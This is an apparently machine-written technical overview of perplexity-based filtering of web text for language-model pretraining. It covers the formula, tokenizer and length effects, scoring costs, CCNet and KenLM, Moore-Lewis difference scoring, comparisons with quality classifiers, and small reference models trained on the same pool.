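# Perplexity filtering of pretraining text with small models, and the risks of repeating it

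## Why web text is filtered and what perplexity measures

Perplexity filtering is a way to choose training text for a large language model. A small language model scores every document in a collection by how well it predicts the document's words. Developers then train the large model on the documents whose scores fall in a chosen range. They can also repeat the procedure, using a model trained on filtered text to score documents in the next round, but mistakes from one round may then carry over into the next.

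### From web pages to a corpus

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives higher probability to the pieces that actually came next. The first and longest phase of training is called pretraining, and the text used in it is the pretraining corpus.

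Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that downloads pages in bulk and publishes them. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes uncompressed. Only a small part of such an archive is writing. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed page files and 5.84 tebibytes of compressed extracted text, about 7% as much. The extracted text still contains menus and boilerplate. For that reason, *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, used text newly extracted from the page files instead.

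*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes cleaning an Arabic corpus in the usual order: extract the text, keep pages in the wanted language, apply simple rules and remove duplicates, then use models to judge quality.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of documents left after each stage of filtering for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules removed pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then picked out the English documents, and a last set of rules dealt with individual sentences. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, the team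 deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as page headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number. Some teams depart from the conventional order of these steps. Ettinger and colleagues identified the language after applying most of the rules, and the *MoganBert-TR* pipeline runs its quality model before it removes duplicates.

Rules catch text with surface flaws, such as abnormal sentence lengths or banned phrases, but they do much less against grammatical filler without those flaws. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another web-cleaning pipeline, concludes that removing such "semantically weak" content typically takes a model. One option is a quality classifier, which learns to distinguish wanted from unwanted text using examples of both; Ettinger and colleagues used one. The alternative, perplexity scoring, needs no examples of unwanted text.

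The reference model is the small model that scores the text, and the final model is the one trained on the text that the filter keeps. The raw pool is the text that goes into the filter, although it has often already been through rule-based filtering and deduplication. The selection rate is the fraction of the raw pool that the filter keeps.

### The formula

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, conditional on the tokens before it. To score a document, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurs, and flips the sign. The result, called the token's negative log-likelihood, is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows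 as the token's probability falls.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the standard definition: perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a document x with tokens t₁ to t_N, that is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × [ ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁) ] )

Suppose a document has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

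The base of the exponential has to match the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the average loss in the example is 1.386, and e^1.386 is again 4. Mixing the bases gives either 2^1.386, about 2.6, or e², about 7.4. Published descriptions can make this mistake easy. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) includes pseudocode that raises 2 to the average loss but writes the logarithm without a base, and most software treats "log" as the natural logarithm. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) omits the minus sign, probably a slip of notation, so its formula gives the reciprocal of perplexity (1/4 in the example).

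The harm from such errors depends on how the filter uses the scores. A mismatched base changes every score but keeps the documents in the same order, so a filter that keeps a given percentage of the ranking still selects the same text. A filter with a fixed cut-off, such as "drop everything above 500", selects quite different text. Using the reciprocal reverses the order, so a filter that keeps one end of the ranking would keep the wrong end. The reversal makes little difference to a filter that discards both ends, as Seo and colleagues' does.

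### What else moves a score

Perplexity is based on an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the four-token document above into two longer tokens, and a model using it gives the whole document the same probability, 1/256. The total negative log probability is still 8 bits, but the average rises from 2 bits per token to 4, and the perplexity rises from 4 to 16, even though the text and the quality of the prediction are the same.

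Vocabulary size affects perplexity even before training. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Such a model's average loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals the vocabulary size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore has twice the perplexity of one with 50,000, though neither has been trained.

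The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes. If the example document is 16 bytes long, both tokenizers give 0.5. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, uses this measure to compare models with different vocabularies. It is fairer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it still depends on the tokenizer. They compared two released tokenizers that each have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens but build them by different methods, and found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between models that had learned nothing.

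Most of this is harmless within a single filtering run, because one reference model with one tokenizer scores the whole pool. It matters when somebody reuses a threshold chosen for a different model. Even two models that share a tokenizer will give different perplexities. A larger or longer-trained model usually gives lower ones, and a model trained on news articles will give news articles lower perplexities than a model trained on code does. A threshold such as "perplexity below 500" is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows which model computed the perplexity.

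Length is a more awkward problem because it distorts comparisons within a single run. The first tokens of a document are hard to predict because there is little or no context before them, and later tokens get easier as context builds up. Suppose the first token of any document takes 10 bits to encode and every later token takes 3. A ten-token document then averages 3.7 bits per token, for a perplexity of about 13, while a thousand-token document averages 3.007 bits, for a perplexity of about 8. A perplexity cut-off of 10 would separate them only because of their length. *LMD3* (2024), a study of how the density of training data around a text affects a model's performance on it, found this effect in real data and had to restrict its comparison to texts within a range of lengths where perplexity was fairly stable.

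Very long documents cause a similar problem. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context length, so the scorer has to split longer documents into windows. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a context length of 2,048. This requires three windows, the last only about 400 tokens long, and the model processes each one without access to the text before it. Overlapping windows reduce this effect, but the model then has to process much of the text more than once.

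Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, avoid unequal lengths by joining all the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cutting the result into sequences of exactly 2,048 tokens. Every score is then an average over the same number of tokens. The drawback is that the filter scores sequences instead of documents. A sequence may contain the end of one page and the beginning of another, and the filter must keep or remove both together.

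### Why the scorer is small

The reference model has to process every token in the raw pool, including all the text that the filter will throw away. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the customary estimates. Running a model over text costs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about 6, because the model must also work backwards through its calculation to adjust the parameters. (These figures leave out part of the cost of handling context, which is minor at ordinary context lengths.)

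For a pool of one trillion tokens, a reference model with 125 million parameters therefore needs 2 × 125 million × 1 trillion = 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. One with 7 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10²², which is 56 times as many. Converting operations into machine time requires a guess about how efficiently the hardware runs. *It's All Training* (2026) assumes that an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, reaches 20% of its peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second, and the table below is based on the same assumption. The table's last column compares the scoring with the training of a 7-billion-parameter final model for one pass over half the pool.

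| Reference model | Operations to score 1 trillion tokens | H100 hours | Scoring cost relative to training the final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | about 350 | about 1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10²² | about 19,700 | about 67% |

The last column gets worse as the filter gets stricter, because the whole pool must be scored but only the text that survives is used for training. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) includes this difference in its own compute estimates. If the filter kept a tenth of the pool instead of half, scoring with the 7-billion-parameter model would take more than three times as much compute as the training.

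These figures are optimistic. Seo and colleagues needed 56 GPU-hours to score about 6 billion tokens with a 137-million-parameter model, though on cards much weaker than an H100. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take over 9,000 GPU-hours. Training the reference model took another 160 GPU-hours. This only has to be done once, so it accounts for most of the compute when the pool is small and a shrinking share as the pool grows.

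Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, studied how to select data when one computing budget must cover both selection and training. From more than 600 training runs, they estimated that perplexity selection is the best use of that budget only when the model being trained is at least about five times the size of the scorer. They studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, so the exact ratio may differ for pretraining. However, a 7-billion-parameter model is 56 times the size of a 125-million-parameter scorer, far above that threshold.

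The need to save compute also explains why the perplexity filter tends to come late in the pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents, and scoring them all would have meant processing 26 times as many as they had left after rules and deduplication.

### Resemblance or difficulty

A low perplexity means that the reference model predicted the text well. How to interpret this depends on the model's training data, and practitioners differ in the data they use.

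Some developers train the reference model on a corpus they trust, as *CCNet* (2019) did with Wikipedia. Perplexity under this clean-text reference model measures how closely a text resembles the trusted corpus. With Wikipedia as the reference, text that reads like an encyclopedia scores low, while garbage and good forum posts both score high. If resemblance is the goal, the natural choice is to keep the low-perplexity text.

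Others, among them Ankner and colleagues, train the reference model on a random part of the corpus they want to filter. This model learns the web's patterns, including the bad ones, and its perplexity measures how hard a document is to predict for a model trained on similar text. Marion and colleagues, who tried both kinds of reference model, describe low-perplexity text as the "easy" data. It is often repetitive or formulaic, and the final model can learn little from it. High-perplexity text includes both broken text and text that is merely dense or unusual. Developers therefore consider keeping the middle of the ranking and sometimes the top. They also have to exclude the reference model's training text from scoring, because a model predicts text better after training on it, however hard that text was to predict before.

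For example, a clean-text reference model trained on Wikipedia should give a cookie notice a high perplexity, because Wikipedia articles do not contain such notices. A same-pool reference model has been trained on thousands of slightly different cookie notices, so it should predict this one almost word for word. A filter that keeps the lowest-perplexity text would discard the notice under the first model and rank it near the top under the second.

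## Scoring text by its resemblance to a clean corpus

The best-known clean-text filter is part of *CCNet*, a pipeline that researchers at Facebook AI built to turn Common Crawl into separate corpora for 174 languages. Its reference models are tables of statistics about short word sequences in Wikipedia, rather than neural networks, so they need very little compute. Later projects have reused both the method and the models.

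### The CCNet pipeline

CCNet processes one Common Crawl snapshot at a time. The published figures come from the February 2019 snapshot, which held about 24 terabytes of text.

The pipeline first removes repeated paragraphs. It converts each paragraph to lower case, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short fingerprint of the result. Paragraphs with the same fingerprint count as duplicates. Duplicates, including many menus, cookie warnings and contact details, made up 70% of the text.

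Next, a small classifier identifies the language of each page, and the pipeline discards pages whose top score is 0.5 or less. The team put this step second because many pages in other languages contain English boilerplate, and the classifier mistook some of them for English when the boilerplate was still there.

For each of 48 languages, the team trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram language model on that language's Wikipedia. In its last step, the pipeline computes the perplexity of every paragraph, ranks the pages, and splits each language's pages into three equal parts: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail (highest).

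Each language has its own thresholds because the reference models differ in quality. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, so shared thresholds would have penalised good pages in languages with small Wikipedias.

### N-gram models and smoothing

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so a 5-gram model uses only the previous four. Training is mostly counting. If the word "prime" occurs ten times in the training corpus and "minister" follows it six times, the simplest estimate of the probability of "minister" after "prime" is 6/10.

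This estimate gives zero probability to any word that never followed "prime" in the corpus. A single zero makes a document's perplexity infinite, and almost any web page contains some sequence that Wikipedia lacks. Heafield's lecture slides *Language Modeling* (2011) give the example of a model that only counts how often each whole sentence occurred, which gives every new sentence a probability of zero.

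Smoothing solves this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the kind that CCNet uses, subtracts a fixed discount from every count. With a discount of 0.75, the three words after "prime" keep 5.25/10, 2.25/10 and 0.25/10. These add up to 0.775, and the remaining 0.225 goes to the whole vocabulary. For two-word sequences the formula is

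P(w | v) = max(c(v, w) − D, 0) / c(v) + λ(v) × P_cont(w)

where c counts occurrences, D is the discount, λ(v) is the leftover probability (0.225 here) and P_cont(w) is the share of it that word w receives.

A word's share depends on how many different words it follows, not on how often it occurs. "Francisco" may be common in Wikipedia, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is an unlikely guess after "prime". "Report" follows hundreds of different words, so it gets a larger share. A 5-gram model applies the same procedure at every length, falling back from four tokens of context to three, then two, and so on.

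CCNet runs its models with KenLM, a software library whose name many developers now also use for the models themselves. *KenLM*, Heafield's 2011 paper introducing the library, describes how it stores a probability for each known n-gram, along with a penalty for falling back to a shorter one. To score a token, the program looks up the longest matching n-gram and applies any penalties, which doesn't require a graphics processor. The faster of the library's two storage formats answered queries 2.4 times as fast as SRILM, a widely used toolkit at the time, and used 57% as much memory.

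Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) used that design in *Rethinking KenLM* to score 211 million web documents in 37 minutes on one rented 128-core machine. They put the cost at $1.42.

KenLM's n-gram scores detect garbage well but may not rank the remaining text well. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books, tested whether KenLM scores and other features that take little compute could stand in for perplexity under Qwen3, a family of neural language models. On 3,067 random pages, the KenLM scores helped predict which pages had extremely high perplexity, but almost no correlation remained after the team removed the 1% of pages that were outliers. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the 14-billion-parameter model's scores well, so the team used it instead. The n-gram and neural scores evidently rank ordinary text quite differently,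 though neural perplexity is not itself a measure of quality and the result may not hold for web pages.

### Testing the three parts

The CCNet team trained word vectors on each third to check whether the ranking was meaningful. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The standard test is to solve analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?", by adding and subtracting vectors.

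| Training text | English | Polish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Middle | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Tail | 62.0 | 59.9 |

The scores fall from head to middle to tail in both languages. In English, they drop 3.7 points from head to middle and 12.2 from middle to tail, which supports dropping the worst third more strongly than keeping only the best third.

In English, the gap between head and tail is 18 points on analogies about grammar, such as plurals and verb forms, and 13.1 points on analogies about meaning. The test may favour text like Wikipedia, since many of its questions concern capitals and other encyclopedic facts, but that can't fully explain a gap that is wider on grammar.

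The team also trained BERT, an early neural language model, on either Wikipedia or the head of the web corpus. The models trained on web text scored higher in all four languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 3.3 points on average and by 7 in Urdu. This is weaker evidence for the filter because the Urdu web text was about 20 times as large as the Urdu Wikipedia, and the team did not train a BERT on unfiltered web text for comparison.

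Despite these results, the CCNet team did not delete the tail. It contained keyword lists, but also blog comments and specialist forums whose vocabulary was simply unlike Wikipedia's, and the team thought some of this text might suit particular applications. CCNet as published therefore labels pages, and each user decides which to discard.

### Subtracting a general model's score

Text can have low perplexity under a Wikipedia model because it resembles Wikipedia, or because it consists of common words in common orders, which any model of the language would predict well. *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) addressed this problem nine years before CCNet.

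Moore and Lewis, who worked at Microsoft Research, wanted to train language models for machine translation. They had a modest amount of text from the domain of interest and a huge pool of general text, and they wanted to find the sentences in the pool that would help most. Other researchers had scored each sentence by its perplexity under a model of the domain. Moore and Lewis scored it by a difference:

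score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

Each sentence's score is H_I − H_N, where H is the cross-entropy per word. H_I comes from a model trained on the in-domain corpus I, and H_N from a model trained on a random sample of the pool N. Because cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' perplexities. Every sentence that scored below a threshold was kept.

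One method takes a sentence's score under a reference model trained on clean text and subtracts its score under a reference model trained on text from the pool being filtered. Lower scores are better. Suppose the clean text is parliamentary debate and the pool is news. The sentence "That is not the case at all" might score 4 bits per word under both models, while "The committee rejected the amendment to the directive" scores 7 under the parliamentary model and 9 under the news model. The parliamentary model alone would rank the first sentence higher, with a perplexity of 16 against 128. After the subtraction, the first sentence scores 0 and the second scores −2, so the second ranks higher. The subtraction cancels whatever makes a sentence easy to predict under both models.

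Moore and Lewis justified the formula with Bayes' rule. Imagine that the pool contains a hidden subset N_I of sentences just like the in-domain ones. The probability that a given sentence s belongs to it is

P(N_I | s, N) = P(s | I) × P(N_I | N) / P(s | N)

The middle factor is the same for every sentence, so only the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N) affects the ranking. The score above is the negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the sentence's length.

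The division by length is essential. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, so selecting by it mostly meant selecting short sentences. Moore and Lewis found that this worked no better than choosing at random. Dividing by length brought the correlation to 0.04.

For the main experiment, they used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the domain and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the pool. They trained 4-gram models on different selections from the news and measured each resulting model's perplexity on held-out parliamentary text, where lower is better. Training on all the news gave a perplexity of 135. Selecting by in-domain perplexity alone gave 124 at best, using 36% of the pool. Selecting by the difference score gave 101, using less than 7%.

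Moore and Lewis had not shown that translations improved. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) later reported that translation systems trained on the most relevant 1% to 20% of bilingual text are often better as well as smaller. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) calls the difference score the standard method.

Axelrod describes the method as selecting sentences that are like the target and unlike the pool average. The second criterion is harmless when in-domain text is rare, as parliamentary debate is in news, but it matters more when much of the pool is already good. If half the pool matches the target, a perfect general model gives every good document at least half the probability that the target model gives it, so the ratio of target to general probability can never exceed 2. The score can still rank bad documents low, but it barely separates good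 documents from one another.

CCNet, which came later, uses the simpler score that Moore and Lewis had outperformed. *CCI4.0* (2025), a Chinese and English corpus, corrects for easy text in another way. Its developers sorted the documents into 26 subject areas and found that a language model's loss was highest for games and lowest for law, government, science and health. They then removed the 0.5% of documents with the highest loss in each area, so that no document was removed merely because its subject was hard to predict.

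### Modelling the unwanted text

Kim and colleagues kept the idea of subtraction but changed what they subtracted. They trained a "good" KenLM on academic papers and textbook-style text, and a "bad" KenLM on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. Their score for a document x is

score(x) = α × (P_good(x) − μ_good) / σ_good − (1 − α) × (P_bad(x) − μ_bad) / σ_bad

P is the document's perplexity under each model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's perplexities. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts the two models' perplexities on a common scale. The weight α was 0.7, so the good model counted for more. Lower scores indicate better text.

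A politely written casino advertisement might have a perplexity 1 standard deviation below average under the good model and 2 below under the bad one. Its score would be 0.7 × (−1) − 0.3 × (−2) = −0.1. A plain article at −0.8 under the good model and +0.5 under the bad one would score −0.71. The article's lower score ranks it first, whereas the good model alone would rank the advertisement first. One page that the good model let through but the pair removed was an advertisement for online roulette.

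To test the method, Kim and colleagues kept the best-scoring 30% of their 211 million documents and measured what share of the documents that an existing classifier rated highly educational were among them. Random selection would have kept 30% of those educational documents. A KenLM trained on Wikipedia kept 55.3%, the good model alone 70.6%, and the two models together 81.9%. Running both models cost $2.50, compared with $1.42 for one.

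Replacing Wikipedia with better-chosen clean text thus helped more (15 points) than adding the bad model (11 points). Training the bad model on hate speech and profanity instead lowered the pair's score to 73.2%, probably because such text is too unlike ordinary web junk. But these percentages measure agreement with a classifier for educational text, which gives a model trained on textbooks an advantage. Kim and colleagues lacked the computing budget to train a language model on the filtered text, so they could not show that the pair produces better training data.

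In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained a KenLM on about 23,700 adult web pages and used no model of good text. A low perplexity meant that a page resembled the unwanted text, so they reversed the usual test and kept the pages above the threshold. Three years later, another team trained a KenLM on low-quality text and believed they were the first to do so.

The perplexity filter separated harmful from harmless test documents with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 99% at the best threshold. But the harmful examples were web pages, while the harmless ones came from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles, so a filter could do well just by recognising web pages. A classifier trained on the same kind of mixture seems to have done this, since it scored 91% on the test but flagged 65% of a gigabyte of real web text as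 harmful. The perplexity filter flagged about 1% of that text, which is much more plausible.

A filter with a clean reference corpus tends to reject good text of a kind that the corpus lacks. A reversed filter, which uses a reference corpus of adult pages and removes text that resembles it, instead keeps bad text of an unfamiliar kind because that text gets a high perplexity. The reversed filter is therefore better suited to a narrow category that one can collect examples of than to "low quality" text in general.

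### The comparison with classifiers

Unlike the experiments so far, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained modern language models on perplexity-filtered text and on the alternatives, and compared the results. It kept the model and the training procedure fixed and varied only the filter.

The comparison of filters started with web text that had already been through rule-based filtering and deduplication. The perplexity filter used a transformer (the neural architecture behind current language models) with 154 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, books and academic papers. As in CCNet, it kept the documents with low perplexity. Models with 1.4 billion parameters were then trained on 28.8 billion tokens from each filter. Their CORE score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

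| Filter | CORE score |
| --- | --- |
| Pages from the most linked-to sites (top 20%) | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether the text is useful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Perplexity filtering gained 1.5 points, and the best filter gained 2.7. Perplexity's gain is more respectable than it looks, because three of the seven filters did worse than no filtering. Top-k average logits, a related measure that uses the same small transformer, scores how confident the model is that the right word is among its k most likely choices. It beat perplexity by 0.2 points, but the difference is probably noise, since Li and colleagues could not measure how much results vary between runs.

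A quality classifier built with fastText, a text classification library, performed best. It counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, so it is no more sophisticated than a KenLM, and it also runs on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of the kind of text they wanted and 200,000 random web documents.

Such a classifier is closely related to Moore and Lewis's method. With equal numbers of wanted and random examples, an ideal classifier outputs P(s | I) / (P(s | I) + P(s | N)) for a document s. This output increases with the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N), which Moore and Lewis had computed from two language models. The perplexity filter in the comparison used only one of the two, so it had no correction for text that is easy to predict whether or not it resembles the clean corpus.

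The choice of wanted text affected the score more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues got their best result using instructions with their answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this classifier raised the CORE score to 41.0, from 38.3 with no classifier. The score was only 35.7 when they used Wikipedia as the wanted text, and 37.5 when they used a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

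The comparison therefore can't show whether classifiers are better than perplexity in general. The winning classifier was trained on explanations and the perplexity model on Wikipedia, books and papers, and at least part of the gap may come from that difference. When Kim and colleagues gave both methods the same good and bad text, the KenLM pair recovered 81.9% of the educational documents and fastText 74.6%, but they did not train a model on either selection. The obvious addition to Li and colleagues' table would be a Moore-Lewis filter with explanations as its target.

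Developers moved to classifiers anyway, with good reason, because the gains were large on the benchmarks they cared about. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Li and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 25.5% without the classifier, about the same as guessing, and 38.3% with it (under better training settings than in the CORE comparison above).

Classifiers are also easier to adapt to a particular kind of quality, because they need only labelled examples, whereas a clean-text reference model needs a large existing corpus of the desired quality. Since 2024, large language models have supplied the labels. The pattern comes from FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus. A large model rates a sample of pages for educational value, a small classifier learns to imitate the ratings, and the classifier then scores the whole pool. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*,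 call this the dominant approach since 2024. They object to perplexity because it gives good scores to fluent nonsense and bad scores to unconventional but valuable text.

They also criticise the classifiers, noting that a single educational score favours history and science over business, travel and entertainment. They propose replacing these with a set of small language models that label 18 properties of each document. The largest model needs about 10 hours on an H100 chip per million documents, so it would need roughly 2,200 hours to label the pool that KenLM scored for $1.42.

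### Clean-text scoring since 2025

Clean-text perplexity has lasted longest as a filter for languages other than English. Most of the well-known classifiers were developed only for English. Other languages have fewer labelled examples and fewer tested recipes, and for some of them, as *FineWeb2* (2025) points out, even splitting text into words is a problem. But Wikipedia exists in hundreds of languages, and CCNet's models for 48 of them are free to download.

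For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a model for 35 languages, the developers took English web text that classifiers had already selected. For all the other languages, they applied KenLM perplexity filtering and simple rules. The German, Spanish, French and Italian text came from a collection that CCNet had already processed, while text in the remaining languages went through a CCNet-based pipeline. The developers then scored the filtered text with a multilingual classifier, sorted it into three tiers by score, and saved the best tier for the last phase of training.

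The perplexity filter had a bigger role in the previous model, *EuroLLM-9B* (2025). Its developers used the classifier only to choose text for the last two training phases, so the perplexity filter was the only model-based check on the quality of non-English web text in the first and longest phase.

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a similar split in a mainly French and English project. The team took English web text from FineWeb-Edu and French, German, Spanish and Italian web text from RedPajama-v2, a public collection that includes a CCNet perplexity score for each document. They kept the RedPajama-v2 documents that scored between 10 and 1,000. The method probably persists in part because developers can use ready-made scores to filter text without running a model.

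The Lucie team also used CCNet's models on scanned documents, where the problem is misread characters. They read samples, chose a separate cut-off for each collection, and found the scores effective at catching badly scanned text. This fits the result from *Institutional Books*, where KenLM scores could identify little beyond the extreme cases. For two large French collections, a later version of the dataset replaced perplexity with scan-quality ratings supplied with the source.

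*Polish ModernBERT* (2026) also combines a perplexity filter with a classifier. The team labelled 2,520 Polish documents by hand, trained a classifier on them and removed the text it classified as poor. They then discarded documents above a KenLM perplexity threshold. A few thousand labels were enough to train a usable classifier for Polish, which has many speakers and researchers, but the team still thought the perplexity step was worth keeping.

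*BhashaKritika* (2025) applies the method to text that language models wrote in Indian languages. The team trained 5-gram models with Kneser-Ney smoothing, scored a set of clean samples in each language, and set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of those scores. A fifth of the clean samples would therefore fail the test, and the team had to raise the cut-off by hand for languages in which it was rejecting good text.

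For languages with very little text, some developers keep the clean corpus and simplify the score. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) lists every five-character sequence in 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles, scores each document by the share of its five-character sequences that are on the list, and drops the lowest-scoring 15% of documents. The team chose this method because it needs no examples of bad text, and nobody had labelled Somali text for quality. The measure is crude, and it removed 20.6% of the documents that came from Wikipedia itself, a higher rate than for either of the web sources. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), an Urdu model, likewise uses Urdu Wikipedia as the reference for filtering text from noisy bilingual collections, but doesn't apply this step to its main web corpora.

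Other teams don't use such a score. *SozKZ* (2026) describes a Kazakh corpus of 28.4 million raw documents cleaned in nine steps, including language identification, deduplication and limits on links and HTML tags. None of these steps compares the text with a clean corpus, even though the project's sources included Kazakh Wikipedia.

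## Scoring text with a small model trained on the same corpus

A team with no trusted corpus can train a reference model on the same pool of text it wants to filter, then use the model's perplexity to rank documents from easy to hard. Marion and colleagues in 2023 and Ankner and colleagues in 2024 both found that this ranking can help choose training text, but they seemed to disagree about how large the reference model has to be.

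### Perplexity against two costlier scores

Marion and colleagues compared perplexity with two other scores that need no clean corpus. One of them, EL2N (short for "error L2-norm"), comes from computer vision. The error vector at each position consists of the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the token that occurred. Its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the sequence's score is the average length over all positions. If the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives 0.5 to the one that occurred and 0.25 to each of the others, the errors are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the length at that position is about 0.61.

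Unlike perplexity, EL2N has an upper limit, and it barely distinguishes unusual text from very unusual text. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 1 in 100 and another a probability of 1 in 10,000, and in each case spreads the remaining probability thinly over a large vocabulary. Both tokens have an EL2N score of about 1, but their negative log-likelihoods are 6.6 and 13.3 bits.

The other score measures memorization. The team gave a model the first 32 tokens of a sequence, had it generate the next 32 by always choosing the most probable token, and calculated the fraction of those tokens that matched the original. The score is meaningful only if the model has already trained on the text, and it depends on only 64 of the 2,048 tokens in each sequence.

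After rule-based filtering, the pool contained 7.6 billion tokens from a May 2022 Common Crawl snapshot. For each score, the team kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the pool, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. They trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection and measured its perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same snapshot.

Perplexity worked best of the three scores. Keeping the middle half of the ranking lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on the whole pool, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. EL2N and memorization never beat the whole pool and did about as well as random selection, even though they take more compute. Keeping the easiest text was not the best choice for any of the three scores.

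A 1% improvement in perplexity is small, about 0.01 in the average loss per token. But the filtered model was at a disadvantage because it repeated its text more often. All the 124-million-parameter models trained on about 33 billion tokens in total, so the model with half the pool trained on its text almost nine times, compared with 4.4 times for the model with the whole pool.

The team repeated the comparison with final models of 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity selection beat random selection at every selection rate, and the best filtered model had a test perplexity 1.5% below that of the model trained on all the data. However, some models trained on random subsets also beat the one trained on all the data, so the filter may not account for the whole 1.5%.

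Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on six language-understanding tasks. Models trained on filtered data often beat the one trained on unfiltered data, but so did several trained on random subsets. They report that perplexity gave the best results on QQP and QNLI, but their table lists higher scores for EL2N on both.

### The evidence for large scorers

The 0.97% gain came from a scorer with 52 billion parameters, about 420 times the size of the model it was selecting text for. Scoring the pool with it would take roughly 32 times as much compute as training the final model. A scorer this large therefore wouldn't save compute, but the gain shows how well the method can work with a strong scorer.

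Marion and colleagues tried scorers of 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. When they kept the middle or top of the ranking, larger scorers gave better final models. The 52-billion-parameter scorer's best result was 2.2% better than the 124-million-parameter scorer's. Together with the 0.97% figure, this implies that the smallest scorer's best selection was a little over 1% worse than no filtering.

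The small scorer and the three large ones differed in training data as well as size. The small one had trained on a separate part of the same Common Crawl snapshot, while the large ones were commercial models that Cohere had trained on much larger web-scale datasets. The large models might have ranked text better because of their size, their data or both, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model can't do the job.

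The team also found that a scorer's training data matters independently of its size. They trained two 124-million-parameter scorers, one on Common Crawl and one on Wikipedia, and used each to filter the pool. The best selection from the Wikipedia scorer gave a test perplexity 0.69% lower than the best from the Common Crawl scorer. That is about a third of the perplexity gap between the smallest and largest scorers.

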